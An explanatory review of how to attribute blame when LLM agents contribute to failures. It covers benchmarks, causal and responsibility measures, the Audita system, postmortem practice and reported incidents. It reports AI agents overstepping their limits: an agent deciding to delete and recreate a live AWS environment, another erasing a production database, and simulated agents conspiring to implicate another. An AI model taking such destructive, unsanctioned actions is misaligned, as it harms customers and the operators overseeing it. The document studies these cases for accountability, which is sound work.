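The earliest uncorrected error is at step 2, where the reader misreports the guide. The run could still have succeeded after that, because the checker was supposed to compare the draft with the guide. If the writer always carries out an approved draft, failure becomes inevitable at step 4, when the checker approves it. LongRCA Bench would therefore attribute the failure to the reader, while Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the checker. The retailer might want to fix both, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark the other wrong.

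Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a counterfactual version of the definition. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds, and let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i. The decisive step is

i* = min{i : Z(τᵢ) = 0},

the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. In the example, correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have worked, so the formula selects step 2. Applying it in practice involves some guesswork. Liao and colleagues ask a language model to judge whether a correction would have worked, rather than running the agents again. "Inevitable" is also a judgement, since an agent may act differently each time it runs.

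### Accuracy on agent transcripts

Researchers usually report two scores. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a tool names the responsible agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. If the correct answer above is step 2, a tool that chooses step 1 has identified the right agent (the reader agent) but the wrong step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) began research on automating this task. It introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 systems of language-model agents. Each log is marked with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. In tests, the best accuracy in identifying the agent was 53.5%, and the best method identified the step with 14.2% accuracy. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

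Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on Who&When. The table shows the results with the highest step accuracy in that study and in two larger benchmarks, TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) and LongRCA Bench.

| Failed runs | Average length | Model or method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
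|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter runs | 9 steps | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% |
| Who&When, longer runs | 29 steps | Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 39% |
| TraceElephant | about 27 steps | Agent that can re-run the failed system | 67% | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51% | 24% |

Small differences between models mean little here. The scores on the longer Who&When runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test used only 28 of them. If so, Claude Opus 4.8 found 11 of the 28 steps and the newer Opus 5 found 10. Liao and colleagues report step accuracy 3.45 percentage points above the previous best result they compare with on the longer runs, and 4.40 points above on the shorter ones. The gain on the longer runs amounts to about two more runs.

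Agent accuracy can look impressive because some agents do most of the work and make most of the mistakes. In LongRCA Bench, a rule that always names the role most often at fault in each source of data would score 40%. RCTA scores 51%, only 11 percentage points higher.

Information missing from the transcript makes the task harder. Who&When records what each agent produced, but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the decisive step from these records. TraceElephant also includes the agents' instructions, inputs and settings. When the researchers removed these, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% and agent accuracy fell from 66% to 54%. When the tool could re-run the system with a change to a suspected step, step accuracy rose only from 30% to 33%. In most of these tests, the tool had the correct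 answer to the original task, which an operator investigating a real failure may not have.

Accuracy also depends on whether the errors arose naturally. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program that compares the words and letter patterns in different steps. It found the exact step in 91% of runs with deliberately inserted errors, but in only 27% of TraceElephant's natural failures. Inserted errors may leave obvious traces in the wording, but those runs were also much shorter, at about 6 steps, and the program had thousands of them to learn from, compared with about two hundred natural failures. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the gap came from the insertion itself.

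A model that scores low may still contain the information needed to find the right step. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small language models as those models processed the transcripts. When asked directly, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the shorter runs. The classifier trained on its internal activity found the step in 48%, which is close to the much larger commercial models' results. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark, so they may not do as well on a company's own agents.

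### Do longer runs make the task harder?

LongRCA Bench is the most relevant of these tests to delayed harm, because an early error can persist through a long series of later actions. It contains 1,140 failed runs in which agents wrote software, planned trips or used websites, among other tasks. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end, and 28% more than 100 steps before. In one run, an agent treated the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. A later check corrected an arithmetic mistake elsewhere in the budget but left the hotel cost unchanged.

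Zhang and colleagues developed RCTA to handle such long transcripts. It divides a transcript into sections, summarises them and picks out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and any instructions agents gave each other, so the model can judge whether an agent made a mistake or correctly followed a faulty instruction. RCTA found the exact step in 24% of runs, compared with 13% for the best of five earlier methods using the same model. It came within five steps in 37% of runs.

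Stronger models help, but not enough to make the answers dependable. On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 17% when given the whole transcript at once and in 30% with RCTA. The best result on that sample was 31.5%, from Kimi K3 with RCTA.

The length of the runs is probably part of the difficulty. With the same model, the earlier methods found 30% to 36% of decisive steps in Who&When but only 3% to 13% in LongRCA Bench. Within LongRCA Bench, every method did best on the shortest group of runs. Accuracy did not fall steadily after that, however, and RCTA improved from 19% to 24% between the two longest groups. The groups also contained different kinds of tasks, so Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the differences to length alone. Accuracy also did not consistently fall as the distance between the error and the end of the run increased.

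A random guess is also less likely to find the right step in a longer run. The chance is 1 in 9 with nine steps and 1 in 156 with 156 steps. Compared with chance, 24% on LongRCA Bench is a better result than 52% on the shorter Who&When runs, though it is less useful to an operator who needs the exact step.

People find the task hard too. When two annotators independently labelled the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled disagreements, and the researchers removed 60 runs with unresolved problems. Even so, some of the tools' "errors" may be answers that another careful person would accept. An operator could reasonably use a transcript tool to choose which steps to read first, but should not treat its choice as a finding of fault.

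### What the benchmarks leave out

In all these benchmarks, the researchers already know that something failed. The agent benchmarks contain only runs that did not complete their task correctly, so the retailer's case would not qualify. That agent raised the retry limit, saw fewer failed look-ups and closed the ticket, so its run counted as a success on day 1. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that agents can fail silently, and they list finding root causes over long runs as an open problem.

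The tests also do not measure how often a tool attributes a failure to an agent that did not contribute to it. A transcript tool in these tests has to choose a step, and LongRCA Bench excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure faults. Suppose agents contribute to one in five of the retailer's slowdowns, and the retailer gives a tool the log of an agent's run after each slowdown. If the tool always names a step, it will wrongly implicate an agent in four out of five cases, however accurate it is in the rest. A useful test would include incidents in which the right answer is "none of these steps". Root-cause tools need a similar test that includes slowdowns caused only by a busy day.

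Most faults in the service benchmarks also take effect quickly. RCAEval normally supplies 20 minutes of data from around the time researchers injected a fault, so a memory leak has to show up within minutes. At the retailer, the limit was already 4 both shortly before and shortly after checkout slowed on day 15. A tool that compares those two periods might correctly identify the database or the rise in traffic, but it could not find the agent's edit. Pham's thesis notes that researchers have made little use of records of configuration changes, and proposes EventADL, a tool that analyses such events. To trace a slow harm, such a tool would still need records that go back far enough to include the original change.

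These benchmarks also provide records that real investigations may lack. LongRCA Bench supplies the complete transcript of each run, and TraceElephant adds the inputs and settings. By the time a slow harm appears, an operator may have lost the transcript or have only the agent's outputs.

None of the benchmarks described here includes a case where an agent's action damages another system after the run ends. LongRCA Bench comes closest, but it measures delay in recorded steps, and Zhang and colleagues caution that this is not the time until a failure becomes visible. In the retailer's case, the harm came two weeks after the agent's last step and passed through services that do not appear in the agent's transcript.

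The two kinds of tool cannot simply fill this gap together. Suppose that a root-cause tool found the right service 68% of the time and a transcript tool the right step 24% of the time, and that their errors were independent. Both would be right in only

0.68 × 0.24 = 16%

of cases. Neither would have established that the agent's edit affected the database, because that link lies in the change history and in an estimate of what would have happened without the edit.

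Researchers could test directly whether tools can trace delayed harm. They could let agents make many changes to a demonstration system, plant a few latent defects among those changes, and trigger the defects days later alongside unrelated faults. A tool would then have to find the harmful change or correctly report that no agent was involved.

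## What if several actions caused the harm together?

Suppose the retailer's checkout stops working altogether on day 15, and investigators find three changes that strained the stock database: the agent's higher retry limit (A), an engineer's cut in the database's capacity (B) and the traffic from a sale (C). The counterfactual test works well if the database could have handled any two of these changes. Checkout would then have stayed up without A, without B or without C, so all three are causes. Microsoft's November outage, in which a defect, extra traffic and missing capacity coincided, seems to have been of this kind.

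Other combinations give the test more trouble.

### Where the simple test fails

A harm is overdetermined when two causes are each enough to produce it. Suppose the agent sets the inventory service's connection limit to zero, and on the same morning an engineer's firewall change cuts the service off from the database. Either change alone would stop every look-up, so undoing just one would not have prevented the outage, and neither counts as a cause under the counterfactual test. An operator who reverses only the agent's change will see no improvement and may wrongly rule it out as a cause.

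In pre-emption, one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. Suppose the agent deletes a security certificate at 9:00 and checkout goes down. The certificate was going to expire at 9:05, and nobody had arranged to renew it. Checkout would therefore have been down at noon whatever the agent did, so the test finds no effect on the noon outage, even though the deletion took checkout down. The result is still useful for working out the cost, because the agent's action lost the shop only five extra minutes of orders.

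An omission is a failure to act. Suppose a second agent has the job of adding a database server when utilisation passes 85%, and on day 15 it does nothing. Checkout would have stayed up if the agent had added the server, so the test counts this omission as a cause. But it also counts the omissions of everyone else who could have added a server, including the database team and the head of engineering. Logs don't help much because they rarely record something nobody did, so the investigator needs a list of who was supposed to do what.

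*CausalLoss-Fin* measured how often such interactions occur in a simulated payment system where messages could arrive late, twice or not at all. In 28% of the episodes where these faults lost money, the separate effects of repairing each message did not add up to the total loss. In 5.6%, no single repair made any difference, although repairing everything did. In 70 overdetermined cases that the study planted, testing one repair at a time identified none of the causes, while searching for the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss identified all of them. The programs handling the payments followed fixed rules, so the study could replay each episode exactly, which an operator usually can't do. But an operator can still try reversing suspect changes in pairs when reversing each one alone does nothing.

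### The Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of cause meant to handle these cases. It applies to particular events, such as one outage, rather than to averages. The version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later put forward is the simplest. An action, or a set of actions, caused a harm if it meets three conditions:

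1. The action and the harm both happened.
2. If the action had been different, and certain other facts had stayed exactly as they really were, the harm would not have happened. The investigator may choose which facts to hold fixed, or hold none.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

An investigator can handle pre-emption by holding facts fixed. In the certificate example, the expiry never disabled a working certificate, because none was left by 9:05. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and undoes the deletion, checkout stays up, so the deletion is a cause. If the certificate is instead given a later expiry date, checkout still goes down at 9:00, whichever facts the investigator holds fixed, so the expiry is not a cause.

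Neither the connection limit change nor the firewall change meets the second condition alone, but the two together do. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the pair is the cause and each change is part of a cause, while under the earlier versions each change is itself a cause.

Harm from shared load can be harder to judge. Halpern considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes. If it takes 50, the two companies together are the cause, but neither is individually. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is the sole cause, because the smaller company's 60 kilograms made no difference. The same would hold for two agents that add 100 and 60 requests a second to a database with room for 80. Halpern notes that the law would typically count the smaller polluter as a contributor too, and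 concedes that the right answer is unclear.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, besides several revisions by Halpern and Pearl themselves.

The bigger difficulty for an operator is that every verdict depends on a causal model, which lists the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a very similar one. If the model of the certificate outage records only "deleted", "expired" and "checkout down", the deletion and the expiry look interchangeable, and the case becomes one of overdetermination. Two engineers using different models could therefore agree on every log entry and still disagree about the cause. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (Halpern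 and Hitchcock, 2011) discusses what makes a model appropriate.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no definition into a number. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the action became decisive. An action that was not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, and each has degree 1/6.

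At the retailer, if the failure needed the retry change, the capacity cut and the sale together, each has degree 1. Suppose instead that the retry change and either of the other two were enough to bring checkout down. The retry change is still decisive and has degree 1. The capacity cut is decisive only if the sale is removed, and the sale only if the capacity cut is removed, so each has degree 1/2.

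These numbers add up to 2, which is a sign that they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. It also does not account for how much each person contributed. If one person puts 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another adds 100 and the porch collapses, both have the same degree.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Suppose that on day 1 the retailer's agent had grounds to estimate a 10% chance that a capacity cut and a sale would coincide. If the failure needed both events and the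 agent's action, the agent's degree of blame is 0.1, even though its degree of responsibility turned out to be 1. An investigator may also ask what the agent should have known. If the sale was already in a calendar that the agent could read, the agent should have estimated a higher chance.

### Shapley shares

Managers who have to divide a cost want numbers that add up to the total, but counterfactual effects measured separately for each action don't. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. If an investigator varies one step at a time and keeps the other wrong, each looks fully responsible. If the other step is free to come out differently, each can look irrelevant.

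The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing gains among partners, avoids this by averaging. Add the factors one at a time, note how much the harm grows when each one arrives, and repeat for every possible order. A factor's share is its average contribution. With three factors there are six orders, and in each order one factor tips the database into failure:

| Order | Tips it if all three are necessary | Tips it if A needs only B or C |
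|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | B |
| A, C, B | B | C |
| B, A, C | C | A |
| B, C, A | A | A |
| C, A, B | B | A |
| C, B, A | A | A |

If all three factors are necessary, each one triggers the harm in two of the six orders and gets 1/3. If the agent's change needs only one of the others, it triggers the harm in four orders and gets 2/3, while the capacity cut and the sale get 1/6 each. The agent's share is larger because the harm requires the agent's change but only one of the other two factors.

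These shares don't measure the probability that an action caused the failure, how much harm reversing it would have prevented, or fault. The agent's change gets 2/3, although in this example it was certainly necessary for the failure. Reversing that change would have prevented all of the harm, while reversing the capacity cut alone would have prevented none. The sale gets 1/6 although the marketing team did nothing wrong, and the capacity cut would get 1/6 whether the engineer had approval for it or broke a rule.

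The earlier queue calculation shows the same thing for a slowdown instead of a complete failure. The database's response time was 2.1 service times on day 1 with either retry limit. On day 15, it was 6.3 with the old limit and 14.3 with the new one. The agent's change adds nothing if it is counted before the promotion and about 8 service times if it is counted after. Its Shapley share is the average of these, about 4 of the 12 extra service times, and the promotion's share is about 8. But an operator deciding on day 15 whether to restore the old limit should attribute all 8 service times to the agent's change, because the promotion is already running.

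The agent's share also depends on how many factors are listed. If all three factors are necessary and someone points out a fourth, such as a missing alarm, the agent's share drops from 1/3 to 1/4 even though its action hasn't changed. A team can therefore make itself look less responsible by finding more causes.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) explain in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that the Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule that divides the whole loss, treats agents with equal contributions equally, and never lowers an agent's share when its contributions grow. But it can assign an agent more blame after that agent switches to a better way of working, even if the other agents behave as before. A company that rewarded or penalised its agents' developers by Shapley share could discourage improvements.

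A full Shapley calculation also needs the outcome for every combination of factors, which means 8 combinations for three factors and 1,024 for ten, nearly all of which never happened. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, the Shapley method took about 280 replays per episode, while the search for the smallest set of repairs took 2.3. The search is enough for deciding what to fix.

### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system for settling who caused an accident. The system is meant for factories and warehouses where AI models command fleets of robots, and where the robot maker, the software supplier and the operator all have reasons to blame one another.

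In Audita, each agent cryptographically signs every command, cites the earlier messages that led to it, and states its intended effect. The system seals batches of these messages so that later alterations or deletions can be detected. After an accident, it handles pre-emption by dropping any command whose effect never reached the scene. It then grades the remaining commands with Halpern's definition and the 1/(k + 1) rule. It treats a missed duty, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, as a separate event. Finally, it reruns the incident without each supposed cause in turn and reports that cause only if the risk of harm falls.

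The verdict treats causation and breach of duty separately, as negligence law does. An agent is culpable only if it both broke a duty and helped cause the harm. Du and Chen prove that an agent whose signed messages complied with its duties can never be found culpable, even if other agents conspire against it. The conspirators can still make it a real cause of the harm, for example if one of them issues a dangerous command only when it sees a harmless message from the targeted agent. In 600 simulated attacks, the targeted agent's degree of responsibility always rose to 1, but Audita never found it culpable. Another proof covers deleted evidence, which can make the verdict less certain but leaves a visible gap that identifies the missing message's author.

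Du and Chen also prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. An agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake that causes harm, which puts it in both groups. To catch that mistake, an auditor would have to know the right answer.

To test the system, they built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated robot facility. Its designs draw on 42 public records of robot accidents. The one exception is the overdetermined design, which comes from legal and philosophical writing because none of the records contained an accident of that kind. The error in the table is the total gap between the responsibility a method reports and the true responsibility, so 0 is perfect. The average also includes two designs not shown in the table.

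| Method | Over-determination | Pre-emption | Omission | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model reading the whole record | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Counterfactuals, one at a time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Shapley value | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Anomaly detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Audita's zeros are less impressive than they look, because the "true" responsibility comes from the same definitions that Audita applies, though from separately written code, and the simulator can replay every incident exactly. The zeros show that the software computes what it is meant to compute. The Shapley method loses points partly because it measures something different and does not take duties into account.

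For 300 accidents that no agent caused, Audita correctly identified no agent as the cause, but the language models named one every time, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer. An operator who gives a language model an agent's log and asks what went wrong should expect the same bias.

Audita's error was 0.17 on real mistakes made by a team of language models solving school maths problems, compared with 0.22 for the Shapley value and 0.59 for a language model acting as judge. With the smallest model tested, the Shapley value did better than Audita. On the Who&When logs, where Audita could neither rerun the system nor check signatures, it identified the responsible agent in 41% of cases, no better than the language models.

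Most of Audita's assumptions would be hard to meet in the retailer's case. Its guarantees require that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. The retry change reached checkout through a shared database, which doesn't sign or cite anything. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita didn't blame anyone wrongly but missed part of the responsibility.

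Audita also needs an accurate causal model. It builds the model from the citations and from known rules for how commands move the robots, which are exact in a simulator. The retailer would have to supply its own account of how retries, capacity and traffic combine to slow checkout, and a wrong account could produce a wrong verdict even if all the signatures were genuine. The search takes about a second with 8 candidate causes and a minute with 14, and at that rate 20 would take over an hour. Du and Chen exclude harms that build up without crossing a threshold.

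### When every contribution is small

As an example of diffuse causation, suppose forty agents each add 10 requests a second to a database that can handle only 300 more. Together they add 400, and the database fails. Removing any one agent would still leave 390, so no agent counts as a cause under the simple test. Removing an agent would prevent the failure only if at least nine others had already stopped, which gives each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/10. The Shapley value gives each 1/40. Both figures are correct, but they don't help anyone decide what to do because each is the same for every agent.

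Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss the same problem with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish anyway, so they all overfish and the fish die. Each has almost no individual blame, because each was right that holding back would have changed nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first, based on how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate. The group has little blame if they had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a limit. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

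By that standard, a retailer that runs all forty agents has little excuse, because it could easily have coordinated them. That criticism is harder to make of forty companies whose agents all use one supplier's database.

The ways to coordinate that Friedenberg and Halpern mention include legal caps on the catch and sensors that monitor each fisherman. The database equivalent is a shared limit on the total extra load, say 250 requests a second, which the agents draw on as needed. Once they have used it up, the next agent has to wait. A separate limit for each agent would not be enough, since forty agents could each stay within 10 requests a second and still overload the database, and the company may add more agents. A shared limit delays some useful work, and someone has to decide which agents go first, but it works without anyone having to find a culprit. It also makes later investigations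 easier, because an agent that gets around the limit has done something the others have not.

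## How should a postmortem describe the agent's part?

Once the retailer's engineers have worked out what the higher retry limit did to checkout, they have to explain it to people who were not there by writing a postmortem, a review of an incident that gives its timeline, effects, contributing factors and remedies. Other teams will use it to decide what to repair, so a careless sentence about the agent can lead them to fix the wrong system.

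### What goes into a postmortem

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, advises companies to decide in advance which incidents call for a postmortem. Its examples include downtime that users notice, any loss of data, and a monitoring failure that left a person to discover the problem. The handbook also has a sample postmortem about an invented search engine for Shakespeare's works, which goes down for 66 minutes when the discovery of a new sonnet brings a rush of users. The sample lists the root causes (a resource leak in failed searches, combined with very heavy load) separately from the trigger (the sudden traffic). It also lists what went well, what went wrong and where the team got lucky.

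When the harm is slow, the timeline in this format needs to start early enough to include the agent's actions. Timelines often start around the first alarm, which at the retailer came on day 15. Starting there would include the promotion but leave out the agent.

A postmortem should also explain how the system was meant to work. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, did this in its published account of a large outage in October 2025. The account describes a program that updates the company's internet address records. Three copies run independently in different groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one copy fails. The outage began when two copies interfered with each other. A reader who knows why there were three can see that the design was sensible and that it also contributed to the failure.

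Google's handbook calls for blameless postmortems, which identify contributing causes without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so the company never learns how the failure happened and is likely to repeat it. Etsy instead asked engineers to describe what they did and when, what they observed, and what they had expected and assumed.

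The argument applies to the people around an agent, even though the agent itself doesn't fear dismissal. The engineer who gave it the task and the team that set its permissions may both be relieved to read "the AI did it", and the agent's maker may prefer "user error", but neither phrase explains how the failure happened.

### One root cause or several?

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that attributing an accident to a single root cause is fundamentally wrong. Complex systems have many layers of defence, so one fault is seldom enough to cause a disaster. They always contain latent faults, because removing them all would cost too much. An accident happens when several faults combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook thought that people single out one fault to satisfy a social need to place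 blame, and that knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were.

In *The Infinite Hows* (2014), Allspaw made a related objection to the "five whys", a method in which investigators keep asking why until they reach a root cause. Each answer follows one cause and leaves out the others. At the retailer, checkout was slow because the database was overloaded, the overload came from extra attempts, and the extra attempts came from the agent's edit. But investigators could equally attribute the overload to the promotion, and trace it back to a planning meeting where nobody asked about database capacity. Allspaw recommends asking how things happened, which prompts people to describe the conditions.

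The usual reply is that a company can't fix everything. A list of twelve contributing factors, all given equal weight, doesn't help readers decide what to do next. Google includes an entry for root causes in its sample postmortem and asks teams to give each fix an owner and a priority.

The postmortem can satisfy both sides by ranking remedies instead of causes. The retailer can use the earlier queue calculation to do this. With the new limit, the database's response time on day 15 was 14.3 service times.

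| Remedy, if in place since day 1 | Database response time on day 15 |
|---|---|
| A person reviews each live change an agent makes | Probably still 14.3 service times |
| An agent's temporary fixes expire after a day | 6.3 service times |
| A second, identical database server shares the load | 1.9 service times |

Review would probably have changed nothing, because the new limit looked harmless on day 1. An expiry date would have worked better, because the agent had judged the look-up failures to be momentary and there was no reason for its fix to outlast them. The extra server helps most but also costs the most. The retailer can compare these options without deciding which factor was the "real" cause.

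### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, customers in one region lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the changes.

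Amazon replied in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The company told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It also said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem.

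These accounts appear to conflict, but they answer different counterfactual questions. Write Y(role, actor) for what happens with a given set of permissions and a given actor doing the work. The observed outcome is

Y(broad role, agent) = interruption.

Amazon's explanation compares this with Y(narrow role, agent). With narrower permissions, the agent could not have deleted the environment, so the role made a difference. The newspaper's account suggests a comparison with Y(broad role, engineer). If an engineer would have made a smaller repair, the agent's decision made a difference too, and both it and the role were contributing factors.

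Amazon remarked that any tool *could* have done the same, but the second comparison depends on how likely each actor was to do it. Suppose an engineer with this role would delete a live environment in 1 of every 1,000 such tasks, and an agent in 1 of every 50. Amazon's remark would still be true, but giving the task to the agent would have made the interruption twenty times as likely. Amazon also called the agent's involvement "a coincidence", which would be right if the two rates were equal.

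Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim is relevant, but the company's post includes no error rates to support it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. CodeRabbit sells software for finding such issues, and faults in code are a poor guide to how often an agent will delete something it shouldn't.

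The Decoder argues that Amazon's later safeguards, which included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems, are hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. The safeguards are compatible with user error, since companies often add a check after a person makes a mistake. But the choice of peer review implies that its absence contributed to the incident. A second engineer would have had a good chance of stopping the plan to delete a live environment because, unlike the retailer's new limit, such a plan looks dangerous at the time.

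The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. As GeekWire points out, Amazon sells these agents to AWS customers, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer the explanation about permissions, though that doesn't make the explanation wrong.

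Nolan reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. Grigorev named the mistake, but also wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed a safety check by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. His account covers the setup, the agent and the missing check, so readers can see how each contributed.

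### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026 four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping website within a week. One lasted six hours and locked customers out of checkout, account details and prices. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, devoted part of a regular weekly meeting to them. A briefing document for the meeting at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Nolan attributes the report of the deletion to CNBC.

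In its post, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon concluded that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

The deletion is hard to interpret, because an editor may have removed a claim that was wrong or one that was accurate but embarrassing. The two documents also don't necessarily contradict each other. Amazon's count covers outages in a single week, while the briefing described a trend over several months. "AI-assisted" is also a wider category than "AI-written", because it can include a change that a person makes on an AI tool's advice.

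Amazon's explanation describes a chain with at least four links before the website failed:

| What happened | What could have prevented the next step |
|---|---|
| A page in the internal wiki went out of date | An owner who had to review the page regularly |
| An AI tool inferred inaccurate advice from it | A check of the page's age, or of its contents against the live system |
| An engineer followed the advice | A test, or a second engineer's opinion |
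| The error affected more of the site than it should have | A limit on how much of the site one change can reach |

The AI tool is one of the links in the chain, so it is hard to see how the cause could be "unrelated to AI" in the ordinary sense. The claim would be defensible if the engineer would have read the same page and made the same mistake without the tool. Whether that is likely depends on what "inferred" means here. If the page contained the wrong instruction and the tool repeated it, a person might well have followed it too, although they might also have noticed the page's date. If the page was merely old and the tool drew a conclusion that the page did not support, the mistake was largely the tool's. Updating the wiki would fix the repeated instruction but not the faulty reasoning.

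Last Week in AWS, a publication that comments on Amazon's cloud business, highlighted Amazon's insistence that no AI-written code was involved. An operator has little reason to care whether an AI tool wrote bad code or gave an engineer bad advice, since either can take down a website. Bad advice is harder to trace because the change history will show only the engineer's name, leaving the engineer's conversation with the tool as the only record of where the idea came from.

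Reports of the remedies conflict too. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues, but Amazon denied introducing any new approval rule for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers must document their changes and get two reviews. Amazon's denial and the reset are compatible if the reset applies to all changes, AI-assisted or not. An advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to decide whether a change counts as AI-assisted.

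### How readers assign causes

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments on how people judge causes when a person and an AI system both contribute to a harm. Participants in the UK and the US read a short story in which someone hacks bank accounts to make money, and customers lose savings or other funds. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

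The researchers varied who chose the goal (making money) and who chose the means (hacking). The table shows the average causal ratings from the second and third experiments, in which 52 to 82 people judged each version.

| Version of the story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses goal and means, AI carries them out | 82 | 62 |
| Person chooses goal, AI chooses means and acts | 51 | 80 |
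| AI chooses goal and means and acts | 48 | 78 |
| AI chooses goal and means, person carries them out | 84 | 56 |
| AI chooses goal, person chooses means and acts | 93 | 27 |

When one party both decided to hack the accounts and did it, participants rated that party as the main cause, whether it was a person or an AI, but they rated a person higher than an AI for the same decision (93 versus 80). When the instructions already included the hacking, they rated the person higher than the AI, whether the person gave the instructions or carried them out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little freedom to refuse.

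The Cost Explorer incident, as the Financial Times reported it, resembles the second version because engineers set a task and the agent chose to delete the environment. Many readers will therefore find "user error" unconvincing, whatever the facts about the role. They may accept it more readily for the wiki incident, where an engineer took the final step. The comparison is loose because the stories involve an obvious crime, while the Amazon incidents were accidents.

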